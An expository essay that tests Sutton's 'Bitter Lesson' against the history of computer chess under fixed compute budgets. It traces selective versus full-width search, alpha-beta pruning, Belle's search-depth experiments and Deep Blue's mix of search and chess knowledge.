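# Does the Bitter Lesson hold when compute is expensive? The evidence from chess

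## Sutton's claim and the condition it depends on

The bitter lesson is the claim that, over the history of artificial intelligence research, general methods that improve with more computation have ended up beating methods that build in researchers' own knowledge of a task. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, named the lesson in a short web essay in March 2019. His first example was computer chess, above all the 1997 victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

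The claim rests on computation getting steadily cheaper. But many people who need a program must get good answers with the machine and money they have now. Chess is a good way to test whether the lesson holds for them, because programmers have worked on the game since the 1950s on machines of very different speeds, and match scores make it possible to compare their programs.

### The argument, step by step

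Sutton's argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) begins with an exponential fall in the cost per unit of computation. He treats Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, as one instance of this trend. Over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, he writes, "massively more computation inevitably becomes available".

Researchers, though, plan only as far ahead as their current project. They want an improvement they can show soon on the computer they already have, and the obvious way to get one is to build their knowledge of the domain into the program. Sutton grants that this "always helps in the short term" and satisfies the researcher.

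Later the gains level off, and the knowledge starts to get in the way. Time spent on hand-written rules is not spent on methods that scale, and people grow attached to the approach they have invested in. The rules also tend to complicate a program, which makes it less suited to using a much larger machine. Only this last problem lies in the program rather than in the people who write it. Sutton says that knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other", but that in practice they tend to. A team that avoided the bad habits could presumably have both, and some of the strongest chess programs test whether that is possible.

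In the final step, the opposing camp makes the breakthrough with search or learning. Search means trying possible actions and following their consequences. Learning means adjusting a program based on data or experience. Sutton singles them out because both seem able to keep using more computation without limit. He finds the same sequence in the board game Go, about twenty years after chess, and in speech recognition, where statistical methods won a 1970s competition against systems that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks displaced programs that looked for edges and other features researchers had chosen.

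Sutton chose these cases already knowing the outcome, and he gives no figures for the computation either side had. The cases show which side won in the end, but not how long the knowledge-based program stayed ahead or at what machine size it would have fallen behind.

### The condition

Sutton states the condition in a parenthesis. He writes that most AI research has proceeded as if the computation available to a program were constant, in which case "leveraging human knowledge would be one of the only ...". So he is criticizing his colleagues for misjudging the future price of hardware. If the price had stayed the same, they would have been right, or nearly right.

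"One of the only ways" allows for another, since a better general algorithm can get more out of the same machine. Sutton made this explicit in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview that he and his former student Javed gave to the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. "You need fancy algorithms," he said, so long as they will scale with computation. A programmer with a fixed machine can therefore add knowledge of chess or find a better way to search, and Sutton warns only against adding knowledge.

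Computation is still getting cheaper. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar grows about 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Nvidia's GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times what the P100 cost at its launch in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. At 49% a year, a fixed sum of money pays for about 54 times as much computation after ten years. Sutton's rule of thumb in the Sequoia Capital interview, a doubling every 18 months, gives about 100 times. The trend is somewhat slower than his rule, but the condition holds for anyone who can wait ten years and is limited only by money.

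Sutton has since said that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn mainly from text that people wrote, both fit the lesson and break it. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he said they use massive computation but also put in a great deal of human knowledge, and he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. At MIT in May 2026 he left the outcome open, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). He also told Patel that the lesson is "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and need not hold for the next seventy years.

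Sutton himself has turned towards small power budgets. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he announced a new company, Oak Lab, whose goal is an agent that keeps learning on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. Javed, the co-founder, told Sequoia Capital that the full target, a trillion-parameter model on 20 watts, is impossible with current technology, because just holding that many parameters in memory would probably take more power. Sutton replied that if 2,000 watts are enough today, two orders of magnitude of Moore's law will bring the figure down to 20 in ten years, so his argument for low-power AI also depends on computation getting cheaper.

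### Two questions that people run together

The long-run claim is that over decades, as a research field gets more computation, the general method will eventually overtake the knowledge-based one and stay ahead. Someone can accept this claim in full and still not know what to build today for a given machine and deadline.

People nevertheless use the lesson as present-day advice. Sonya Huang, who interviewed Sutton for Sequoia Capital, said that "bitter lesson" may be the phrase she hears most in her meetings, where people ask whether a given approach is "bitter lesson pilled". ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* distinguishes a "soft" reading, that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to those relying on computation, from a "hard" one, that scale is all you need. Neither reading covers what a programmer with a small compute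 budget should do.

Sutton's remark that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term is only a partial answer. It concerns the effect of adding knowledge to a given program. We need separate evidence to know whether a program full of knowledge beats a rival with a different design that spends the same time on plain search.

### How a chess program chooses a move

Each legal move in a chess position leads to a new position, where the opponent has a list of possible replies, and so on. This branching structure is called the game tree. Chess programmers measure depth in the tree in plies. A ply is one move by one player, so a move by White and a reply by Black make two plies.

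The tree is far too large to search to the end of the game unless the end is close. The program therefore stops at some depth and scores the positions there with an evaluation function, a formula that estimates who stands better without looking further ahead. The simplest one counts material, usually with values of 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. It subtracts Black's total from White's, so a positive score favors White.

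Programs use a rule called minimax to choose a move from those scores. White picks the move with the highest score, assuming Black will answer with the reply that has the lowest. Suppose that material is level and White has just two moves to consider. White's queen can take a pawn that a black knight defends, or White can make a quiet move elsewhere. Black has two replies to each.

| White's move | Black's reply | Score after two plies |
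|---|---|---|
| Queen takes pawn | Knight takes queen | 1 − 9 = −8 |
| Queen takes pawn | Something else | +1 |
| Quiet move | Sensible reply | 0 |
| Quiet move | Reply that loses a pawn | +1 |

Black would answer the capture by taking the queen, so the capture is worth the smaller of −8 and +1, which is −8. The quiet move is worth the smaller of 0 and +1, which is 0, so White plays it. A program that searched only one ply would have compared +1 with 0, taken the pawn and lost its queen.

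If the one-ply program is given a rule from a beginner's manual, never to take a defended pawn with the queen, it finds the quiet move too. It scores two positions, where the two-ply search scored four. In a real position, with around 30 legal moves for each side, it would score about 30 positions and the two-ply search about 900. The rule replaces a whole ply of search with much less computation, so a programmer with a slow computer should include it.

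The rule is also sometimes wrong. If White can answer the knight's capture with checkmate, giving up the queen wins the game, and a program that obeys the rule never finds out. A search of three plies does find out, and it needs nobody to have thought of the exception. On a fast enough machine the rule has stopped helping and started to do harm, which is Sutton's plateau on a very small scale. (The searching program has not done without human knowledge either. Somebody had to tell it that a queen is worth nine pawns.)

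However, search depth grows slowly with computation. With thirty moves per position, searching every line reaches 900 positions at two plies, 27,000 at three, 810,000 at four and 729 million at six. Each further ply multiplies the work by thirty, so a hundred times as much computation adds only a little more than one ply. Real programs do considerably better because they can skip many lines without risk of changing the chosen move. How much better they do depends on the search algorithm, so we can tell little about a program's search depth from its compute budget without knowing which algorithm it uses.

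Playing strength needs a measure as well. Chess uses the Elo rating, after the physicist Arpad Elo, who devised it. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, the formula for A's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

For a lead of 100 Elo points, the exponent is −0.25, ten to that power is about 0.56, and E is 1 / 1.56, or about 0.64, so the stronger player can expect about 64 points from 100 games. Because only the difference in ratings matters, a tester can compare how many Elo points a program gains from a faster processor with how many it gains from a better evaluation function.

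Chess also favours general methods in a way most tasks do not. A program that knows the rules can generate as many games as its owner will pay for, and ICLR Blogposts contrasts this with language, where people have to write the text. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that a program can plan in games because "we know how the moves work", whereas in most of the world it would first have to learn what its actions lead to. If a general method loses at chess, a shortage of data is therefore unlikely to be the reason, and the budget is the first thing to suspect. If it wins, it might still do much worse on tasks where experience is scarce.

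### Two senses of expensive compute

Computation can be expensive in the sense that the budget is far below what a general method needs. A program that may examine 10,000 positions per move can search every line to two plies (900 positions) but not to three (27,000), so it will miss many simple tactics. This can happen even when computation costs almost nothing, as on an old pocket chess computer, because the machine can do too little of it before the clock runs out.

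Compute can also be expensive relative to what the task is worth. The machine exists and can do the job, but it isn't worth running if it costs 100 dollars to solve a problem whose answer is worth one dollar.

Falling prices quickly narrow the gap between what an answer costs and what it is worth. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Neil Thompson of MIT and his co-authors, found that the price of reaching a given level of performance on AI benchmarks has fallen by a factor of about five to ten a year. At that pace, the 100-dollar answer would cost one dollar in two to three years. The paper attributes the decline to market forces and better algorithms as well as better hardware, so Moore's law explains only part of it. It also found that much of the recent progress has required more expensive models, so a new ability tends to be expensive at first and become cheap later.

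A compute budget that is too small in absolute terms is harder to increase when it is limited by a battery, a chess clock or a machine that its owner does not intend to replace. Cheaper chips do not speed up a pocket computer that someone already owns, so its programmer does face the constant computation that Sutton set aside in a parenthesis.

### What to ask of a chess result

A chess result can speak to the fixed-budget question only when three things about it are known.

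1. What was the budget? It may be a number of positions, a number of seconds, an amount of electricity or a sum of money. It also matters when the computation took place, because a program that spent months in training can play with very little at the board, and a count of positions per move leaves the training out.

2. Which method won on that budget? The two sides need comparable machines, or the score partly measures hardware. A win on a computer a thousand times faster, twenty years later, bears on the long-run claim and leaves the earlier contest as it was. Where both methods improve with more computation, the point at which one overtakes the other is something to calculate (a break-even budget).

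3. How much human knowledge did the winner contain? This takes some care, since a system can be useless for anything but chess and still contain few facts about chess that a person wrote down. A circuit that generates chess moves is specialised in that way, and so is a neural network whose only training was chess. Piece values and a rule about defended pawns are knowledge in the sense that Sutton has in mind. The distinction touches his own first example, because the approach that beat Kasparov was, in Sutton's words, a simpler, search-based one "with special hardware and software".

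## From choosing a few moves to searching them all, 1950 to 1983

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published the first detailed plan for a chess program in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). He described two strategies. A Type A program follows every legal move to a fixed depth, scores the positions it reaches and picks a move by minimax. Programmers now call this full-width search. Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves per position and a look-ahead of three moves for each side, or six plies, which makes roughly a billion positions. A machine that scored one position every microsecond, a speed he called very optimistic, would take more than 16 minutes per move. It would also play badly, because it would stop at six plies even in the middle of an exchange of queens, and could count itself a queen ahead when it was about to lose its own.

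Type B, the early form of selective search, makes two changes. The program follows checks, captures and other forcing moves until the position is quiet before applying the evaluation function. It also uses a second function to decide which moves to explore. This function becomes stricter with depth, so the program considers all of its own first moves but only the more forceful replies, and fewer and fewer moves after that.

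Shannon had some evidence that a filter could save a lot of work. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud over a position, and in one session the master examined 16 variations and 44 positions in all. Shannon thought a computer should calculate much more than a person does, because it is fast and accurate but poor at recognising patterns. But he wrote that "a little selection goes a long way", since the number of variations grows a thousandfold with each pair of moves. He also warned against filtering out moves that merely look bad, such as one that leaves a piece where the opponent can take it, because such moves are often very strong.

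The machines of the 1950s were so slow that programmers had little choice but to search only selected moves. The UC Irvine lecture notes *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997) compare two early programs. An exhaustive (Type A) program on the 11-kilohertz MANIAC I at Los Alamos needed 12 minutes to search four plies on a reduced six-by-six board. A selective (Type B) program on a 42-kilohertz IBM 704 searched four plies of full chess in eight minutes and played like a passable amateur.

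The second program had to be selective because its computer was too slow for a full-width search of four plies. In eight minutes, a 42-kilohertz machine runs about 20 million cycles, or about 25 for each of the 810,000 positions in such a search. That is too few to make a move, add up the material and compare the result. On that machine, with that algorithm, a full-width search could have reached only two or three plies.

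### Alpha-beta pruning

Programmers could change the algorithm without a new computer. Minimax examines every reply to a move, even though a program can often prove from only some of them that the move is worse than one it has already examined. Suppose White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, with the scores below. The program works from left to right and from top to bottom.

| White's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Value of the move |
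|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +1 | +4 | +1 |
| B | −7 | (−2) | (0) | at most −7 |
| C | +3 | −6 | (+1) | at most −6 |

By minimax, move A is worth +1. The first reply to move B scores −7. The other two replies might be even better for Black, but they cannot make B worth more than −7, and White already has A. The program therefore drops B and never scores the replies in brackets. The first reply to move C does not rule it out, but the second scores −6, so the program drops C too. It has scored six of the nine positions and chosen the same move as it would have after scoring all nine.

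In a deeper tree the program applies the same reasoning at every level and for both players. It tracks alpha, the score White can already guarantee, and beta, the score to which Black can already hold White. When alpha reaches beta, nothing further in that part of the tree can affect the choice, so the program stops searching there. Skipping a reply also skips every position that follows it, so the savings grow quickly with depth.

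The savings depend on the order of the moves. If the program had taken the same moves in the order B, C, A, each would have looked better than the last, and it would have scored all nine positions. If it had tried the strongest reply first every time, it would have scored five. For a tree with b moves in every position and a depth of d plies, the smallest possible number of end positions, or leaves, is

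b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1,

where the brackets mean rounding d/2 up and down. Each term counts the leaves in one half of a proof. To prove that White can get at least a certain score, the program needs one good move for White at each of White's turns but must answer every reply by Black, which takes b^⌊d/2⌋ leaves. To prove that White cannot get more, it must try every White move but needs only one good reply to each, which takes b^⌈d/2⌉. The two halves share a single leaf, the end of the line with best play by both sides, hence the minus one. For the small tree above the formula gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5.

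*Computer Chess and Search* (Marsland, 1991), a survey by a programmer who competed in the tournaments of the period, gives the average number of legal moves in a chess position as about 35. The number of leaves at four plies then falls from 35^4 = 1,500,625 to 1,225 + 1,225 − 1 = 2,449. The last two columns of the next table show how long the smaller number would take to search at 10 positions a second, about the speed of a leading program of 1967, and at 3,600, the speed of the leading program of 1978.

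| Depth in plies | All leaves | Fewest leaves with pruning | Time at 10 per second | Time at 3,600 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 | 7 seconds | under 0.1 seconds |
| 4 | 1,500,625 | 2,449 | 4 minutes | 0.7 seconds |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 85,749 | 2.4 hours | 24 seconds |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3,001,249 | 3.5 days | 14 minutes |

At its best, alpha-beta searches about twice as deep for the same number of leaves. Each extra ply multiplies the work by about six on average (the square root of 35) instead of by 35.

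Alpha-beta contains no knowledge of chess. It needs two players who move in turn and have opposing goals, and it works equally well for draughts. In Sutton's terms, it is a better general algorithm. Marsland traces the idea to John McCarthy's group at MIT and to a 1958 paper by Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon. In 1975, Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore gave what Marsland considers the most elegant proof of the formula.

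Programs do use chess knowledge to decide which moves to try first. Marsland quotes the rule of James Gillogly, who wrote the program Tech, that captures should be tried first because they often refute bad moves. A program can also remember which moves caused cut-offs elsewhere in the tree. It can search one ply, then two, then three, and start each search with the best line from the one before. Marsland found that combining such methods brought the work close to the theoretical minimum at odd depths.

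The same chess advice is much safer for ordering moves than for discarding them. If one of these ordering rules is wrong, the program takes longer but still finds the same move, whereas a wrong Type B filter may discard the right move before the program examines it.

Alpha-beta would have changed the calculation for the IBM 704. With 30 moves per position, it must examine at least 1,799 leaves to search four plies, which leaves about 11,000 machine cycles for each. A search that examined ten times as many leaves would still have had over a thousand cycles for each. A full-width search of four plies may therefore have been within reach of a 1950s computer, though a program also spends time on positions inside the tree, and nobody then had the move-ordering methods that bring a search near the minimum.

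### The selective programs of the 1960s

At first, programmers combined alpha-beta with the filter. Between 1959 and 1962, Alan Kotok and four fellow students at MIT wrote a program for the IBM 7090. They built on the IBM 704 program and added alpha-beta at McCarthy's suggestion. According to Chessprogramming wiki's *Kotok McCarthy Program*, it considered four moves at the first ply, three at the second, two at each of the next two and one at each of the four after that. It therefore searched at most 48 lines of up to eight plies, from a tree with trillions, which led to tactical flaws. In the mid-1960s the program, with McCarthy's backing, lost a match to one from the Institute for Theoretical and Experimental Physics in Moscow.

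Richard Greenblatt, an MIT programmer and a good chess player, thought he could improve on Kotok's work. Computer History Museum's *Getting Going* records that he added fifty heuristics, or rules of thumb, drawn from his own knowledge of the game. In 1967 his program, Mac Hack VI, became the first to play in a tournament against people, and it earned a rating of 1400, the level of a good high-school player. It used a plausible-move generator to choose which moves to examine. Marsland describes the method as a tapered search, in which the program keeps only the best few moves in each position and usually keeps fewer as it searches deeper.

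Mac Hack looked at about 10 positions a second on a PDP-6 computer and used 16K of memory, according to Chess.com's *MacHack Attack*. At that speed it would cover about 1,800 positions in three minutes. Full-width search needs at least 1,259 leaves for three plies and 2,449 for four, so Mac Hack could have searched at most three plies in full. It was therefore reasonable to use a filter that could follow a few sensible lines further.

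Two things weaken Mac Hack as evidence for knowledge over search. First, its speed of 10 positions a second was partly a result of its design, because a program that consults fifty rules takes longer over each position than one that only counts pieces. Gillogly's Tech, a few years later, counted material and little else, spent less than 5% of its time on anything specific to chess, and could score as many as 500,000 end positions in one search. Second, the program that Greenblatt set out to beat was also selective. Mac Hack's success shows that more knowledge improved a selective program, as Sutton says knowledge does in the short term, but it does not show how a well-made full-width program would have done on the same PDP-6.

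Mac Hack also used a general technique that outlasted its rules. Different orders of moves often lead to the same position, so Greenblatt's program stored the positions it had scored in a transposition table to avoid scoring them again. Later full-width programs depended on such tables.

### Chess 4.0 and the switch to full width

Selective programs also won the first tournaments between computers. In 1968 students at Northwestern University began a program called Chess, which David Slate and Larry Atkin developed over the next decade. Its early versions won the first three North American computer chess championships, which the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) began holding in 1970. In both 1971 and 1972 the program won all three of its games in a field of eight (Bill Wall, *CHESS x.x Chess Program*, 2020).

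The Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess (Program)* reproduces parts of an account by the program's authors. They say that version 3.6 played "low class C chess", with a rating somewhere above 1400, and that its luck had to run out. The program picked the "best n" moves in each position with the same primitive evaluation function that scored the end of each line. If that function undervalued a move, the program did not follow the move far enough to discover the mistake.

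Sacrifices are the obvious case. A formula that counts pieces gives a very low score to the position right after a sacrifice, so a filter built on that formula discards the move. Marsland thinks this problem ended the early form of selective search. Programmers tried to write a function that could recognise such moves without searching them, but it became too slow to run at every position.

Even a filter that rarely discards the best move can do damage. Suppose it keeps the best move 99% of the time when the program chooses its own next move. Over a game of 40 moves, the chance that it discards the best move at least once is 1 − 0.99^40, or 33%. If it keeps the best move 95% of the time, the chance is 87%. Many of these mistakes would not matter, because the second-best move is often nearly as good. But this calculation leaves out mistakes further down the tree, where the filter can remove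 the opponent's strongest reply and make a blunder look safe.

In 1973, after a suggestion from the psychologist Peter Frey, Slate and Atkin "dumped selective searching in favor of full-width searching", which they described as ostensibly a more primitive algorithm. They rewrote the whole program as Chess 4.0. In August it won the ACM championship in Atlanta with three wins and a draw in a field of 12. The following January it entered a tournament at Northwestern with 50 human players and tied for third place with 4.5 points out of 6, a performance rating of 1736, according to Wall. That rating was well above class C, though it was based on only six games.

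Accounts differ on why Slate and Atkin switched to full-width search, which matters for the fixed-budget question. Wall says that full-width search let the program take advantage of the speed of new computers. Slate and Atkin, in the passages on the wiki, say they had been dissatisfied with the plausible-move generator for years. Versions 3.6 and 4.0 both ran on Control Data computers, so the change of method did not depend on a leap in hardware like those that came later. However, comparing the two versions does not isolate the effect of the new search. The old code was so tangled that its programmers had trouble even finding the evaluation function, and the rewrite also brought a cleaner program and a library of 5,000 opening positions.

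Full-width search did not win every championship at first. At the first world computer championship, in Stockholm in 1974, Chess 4.0 was the favourite but lost to Chaos, a selective program. Kaissa, from the Moscow group that had won the 1960s match, took the title. Slate and Atkin report in *Chess 4.5* (1988, first published in 1977) that their program also failed to win the 1974 US championship, finishing second.

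The clearest effect of hardware came in 1976, when Slate and Atkin entered Chess 4.5 in the class B section of a California tournament. The program was the same version that had played in the 1975 championship, but it ran on a more powerful computer, a Control Data Cyber 170. Though rated 1572, it beat all five of its human opponents, who had ratings between 1693 and 1784. Slate and Atkin still thought of it as a class C player and were surprised by the result. In *CHESS 4.5*, Peter Frey presents the tournament as a test of what a faster machine adds.

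In February 1977 Chess 4.5, running on a Cyber 176, won the Minnesota Open against opponents up to the level of expert (2000 and above). That August Chess 4.6 won all four of its games at the world computer championship in Toronto and then beat Kaissa in an exhibition game. Kaissa was also running on a faster computer than before, an IBM 370/165, and Marsland attributes the result to the American program's more extensive development and testing. The best humans were still stronger than the programs. David Levy, an International Master, had bet in 1968 that no program would beat him within ten years, and he won the bet in 1978 by beating Chess 4.7 in a match. He lost one game, which was the first that any program won against a master, according to University at Buffalo's *Chess and Informatics*.

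In September 1977 Chess 4.6 beat the grandmaster Michael Stean, who was rated 2485, in a speed game. Stean had five minutes for all his moves. The program averaged seven seconds a move, enough to search about 25,000 positions at 3,600 positions a second. Frey suggests that full-width programs may be better at speed chess, relative to people, than at normal tournament chess. If so, cutting the time hurts a person, who relies on knowledge, more than it hurts a program that relies on search. A human player's knowledge differs from a program's, but the game is evidence against the idea that a small time budget always favours the side that knows more.

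### Cray Blitz waits for a faster machine

Robert Hyatt's Blitz also began as a selective program. It used a quick evaluation to discard some moves from every position, and Marsland writes that the time this saved was often not worth the risk. Blitz switched to examining every move after Hyatt's team got the use of a Cray supercomputer, which was fast enough to do this while keeping much of the chess knowledge that took a lot of time to compute. Renamed Cray Blitz, it reached a master's rating in 1981, according to the University at Buffalo, and won the world computer championship in New York in 1983 on a two-processor Cray X-MP.

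So Hyatt's team removed chess knowledge from the filter, where a mistake could lose the game, and kept it in the evaluation function, where a mistake shifts a score somewhat. The program that won in 1983 searched more and still used a lot of chess knowledge. Its win is a fair example of how a faster machine changes where knowledge is useful, but a poor example of a method without human knowledge beating one that had it.

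Selective programs could still do well in the same event. Awit, Marsland's own Type B program from the University of Alberta, tied for second place, its best result.

### Belle, and what a ply is worth

Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories went furthest towards pure search. Their program Belle began as ordinary software that searched about 200 positions a second. They then built circuits to generate moves, evaluate positions and store results. In December 1978, Belle searched about 5,000 positions a second and beat Chess 4.7, which searched about 3,600. By 1981, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, Belle had reached about 160,000, or 800 times the speed of the software version.

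Belle tied for first place with Chaos at the 1980 world championship in Linz and won the playoff convincingly. It scored 3.5 points from four games in a field of 18, according to *Belle*, a tournament record from the International Computer Games Association (ICGA). Marsland calls the playoff perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search "more than compensates for an apparent lack of knowledge". But Belle had purpose-built hardware and Chaos did not, so the result also reflects the difference between their machines.

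Thompson's experiments in the late 1970s avoid that difficulty because Belle played against itself. In the first, one copy of the program searched to a fixed depth and another searched one ply deeper. Thompson ran six matches of twenty games each, from three plies against four up to eight against nine. The copies were otherwise identical, including their evaluation function, so the score measured only the value of the extra ply.

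The three-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply version, which scored 5.5 out of 20 against the five-ply version. By the Elo formula, the deeper searcher's scores of 80% and 72.5% correspond to leads of about 240 and 170 points.

In Thompson's larger second experiment, six versions, each searching a different depth from four to nine plies, played each other in 20-game matches, for a total of 15 matches and 300 games. From the results he could rate all six on a single scale and compare the gain in rating from each extra ply.

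He and Condon checked the gains against a rule from Monroe Newborn, the organiser of the early computer tournaments, that doubling the speed of a brute-force program adds 100 rating points. With good alpha-beta search, each extra ply multiplies the work by about 5.5. Searching one ply deeper therefore takes about 2.5 doublings of speed (log2 5.5), which should add about 250 points under the rule. The measured ratings fitted the rule between four and six plies, but at greater depths, once the program's rating had passed about 2000, they rose more slowly than it predicts.

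Twenty games are too few to measure a single step well. For a match that ends 16–4, the standard error of the score is about nine percentage points if there are no draws, so the true lead could be anything from 160 to 360 rating points, and the drop from 240 to 170 could be chance. The general size of the gain is more secure, because *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1997) also put the score of a program that searches one ply deeper at roughly 80%. Ernst Heinz needed 17,150 games between versions of the program Fritz 6 to show with 95% confidence that the gain shrinks as depth increases. Games between near-copies may also exaggerate the value of depth, since the deeper version searches everything the other does plus one more ply.

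Thompson later recalled that Belle searched eight full plies easily and played at a rating of about 2300. It received a US master's rating and a $5,000 prize in 1983. Thompson had also made what he called a rough back-of-the-envelope estimate that 12 or 13 plies would be enough to compete for the world title. Each extra ply multiplies the computation by 5.5, so searching four more would take about 900 times as much, or some 150 million positions a second. Deep Blue reached a speed of the same order of magnitude in 1997.

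Under Newborn's rule, a program loses about 100 rating points if adding knowledge to its evaluation function halves its speed, so the knowledge must add more than that to be worth including. Thompson found that the gains from more search shrink at higher ratings, so this loss gets smaller as the machine gets faster. A slow program therefore loses the most from a slow evaluation, the reverse of what one would expect if scarce computation simply favoured knowledge. But the knowledge may also be worth more to a slow program, which cannot find the same facts by searching.

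### Scarce computation or bad filters?

One account is that human knowledge worked better while computers were slow, and search took over when they became fast. This fits the 1950s well. With plain minimax on an IBM 704, a program could look four plies ahead only by selecting which moves to search. Selection also made sense for Greenblatt's program, at 10 positions a second. Cray Blitz fits too, since its developers stopped filtering moves when they got a faster machine.

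The other explanation is that the filters were bad and programmers kept them longer than necessary, since a better-designed program could have done without them on the same computer. Slate and Atkin's experience supports this, because they gave up on their filter after years of trying to make it work and succeeded immediately without it on the same family of machines. Alpha-beta, available from about 1960, had already removed most of the computation that made full-width search look hopeless to Shannon.

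The second explanation accounts for more of the evidence from the 1970s, but the tournaments cannot prove it because each team brought its own computer. The records contain no long match between a selective and a full-width program with equal computing power. The question remains open for the 1960s. At Mac Hack's speed, the two methods may have been about equally strong, in which case the team with the better programmer would have won.

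Programs that used much more knowledge to choose moves ran into a different problem, the time they took on each position. David Wilkins's Paradise, which Marsland describes, analysed a position in depth, drew up a small set of plans and searched only the moves that belonged to them. On a standard set of sharp tactical positions it did better than Tech, Chess 4.4 and a typical class A player, while looking at a small fraction of the positions that the full-width programs searched. But it took nine times as long, partly because it ran in a slow interpreted language. Counting only positions makes a program like Paradise look more efficient than it is, because the count leaves out the time taken on each one.

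Parts of Type B survived. Shannon's first change, following forcing moves until the position is quiet, became standard in every strong program, including those called brute force. The brute-force programs searched all moves for the first several plies, then only captures and a few other forcing moves. His second change, filtering out some moves, failed, at least near the start of a line. Nearly all programs still discarded some moves further down, where a mistake does less harm.

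Programs that relied on search still needed chess knowledge. In 1984 Slate's newer program, Nuchess, needed only to beat Cray Blitz in its last game to share first place in the North American championship. Playing White, Nuchess captured a pawn with its rook, and the exchanges that followed left Black with a pawn on its starting square that White could not stop. Even if Black pushed it without delay, the pawn would not become a queen until the fourteenth ply, far beyond the program's normal search. Marsland notes that people see such a threat at a glance. A few lines of code to check whether the king could catch the pawn would have taken much less computation than searching six more plies.

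Condon and Thompson had strong reason to believe in brute force, but they still called selective search "a potentially faster road to high level play". They thought it needed an intellectual breakthrough. Each new ply takes several times as much computation as the last, so someone who could discard moves safely would gain more than a faster computer could provide. In the late 1980s programmers began to find safer tests. One is the null move, in which the program imagines that a player passes. If the position is still good enough for that player to cause a cut-off, the program assumes that a real move would cause one too and skips the full search. The program uses a small search, rather than a rule about chess, to decide what to skip. Such methods later made selective search standard again.

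## Deep Blue in 1997: how much was search and how much was chess knowledge

The project behind Deep Blue, Sutton's first example of the bitter lesson, started as a test of speed. In 1985 Feng-hsiung Hsu, then a student at Carnegie Mellon University, began building a chess machine around a single chip that held a refined version of Belle's move-generating circuits. Hsu (1999) recalled that one of his goals was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran about a thousand times faster.

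In 1988 the resulting machine, Deep Thought, became the first to beat a grandmaster in a tournament. Kasparov beat it easily in a two-game exhibition in New York in October 1989. Hsu and his colleague Murray Campbell had just moved to IBM, where they worked out how fast a machine would have to be to match him. *Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995) put the gap at 350 rating points and added 200 because Kasparov had studied the machine's games, for a total of 550. Thompson's experiments with Belle suggested that each extra ply, which takes six times the computation, adds about 200 points. The machine therefore needed to search about three plies deeper. That required 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 times Deep Thought's speed of 700,000 positions a second, or about 150 million.

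The calculation covers only speed, but the team also kept adding chess knowledge. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) give figures for both in *Deep Blue*. In the table, a feature group is a family of related patterns that the evaluation circuits recognise.

| Machine | First played | Chess chips | Positions per second | Feature groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChipTest | 1986 | 1 | 50,000 | 1 |
| Deep Thought | 1988 | 2–6 | 700,000–2 million | 4 |
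| Deep Thought 2 | 1991 | 14–24 | 4–7 million | 4 |
| Deep Blue (first version) | 1996 | 216 | 50–100 million | 32 |
| Deep Blue (second version) | 1997 | 480 | 100–200 million | 38 |

The first Deep Blue met Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996. It won the first game and the match was tied after four, but Kasparov won the last two to take the match 4–2. According to Hsu, Kasparov won because he had found the machine's weaknesses and played to exploit them.

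In the 1997 rematch Kasparov won the first game and lost the second, and the next three were draws. In the sixth he played a well-known opening blunder on move seven and resigned after 19 moves, which gave Deep Blue the match by 3.5 to 2.5. He had also resigned the second game in a position that analysts soon showed to be a draw. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, thought he had played better chess but failed to use his chances. We cannot learn much about why Deep Blue was strong from six games with two such mistakes, so its design is better evidence.

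### Twelve plies in three minutes

The 1997 machine consisted of 30 linked IBM computers with 16 chess chips each. One chip could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, so all 480 could in theory have searched about a billion. But a master computer had to divide up the work, and it could not keep every chip busy. During the match, Deep Blue averaged 126 million positions a second in searches longer than a minute. Campbell and colleagues estimate that in three minutes, the usual time for a move, it reached a full-width depth of 12.2 plies on average.

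The formula for alpha-beta pruning provides a check on that depth. With 35 moves in every position, the smallest possible number of leaves at 12 plies is 2 × 35^6 − 1, or about 3.7 billion. In three minutes Deep Blue searched about 23 billion positions, six times as many. That margin is believable. The formula counts only leaves, so it omits the positions inside the tree. Following captures until the position is quiet multiplies the number of positions by two to four, by Hsu's estimate. Move ordering is never perfect, and Deep Blue also followed some lines far beyond 12 plies. (The formula is only a rough guide, since a transposition table can bring the count below the supposed minimum.)

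Without alpha-beta, a general algorithm from the 1950s, Deep Blue could have searched only between six and seven plies deep with 23 billion positions, so nearly half of its depth came from that algorithm. A plain minimax search to 12 plies would have taken the same machine about 850 years.

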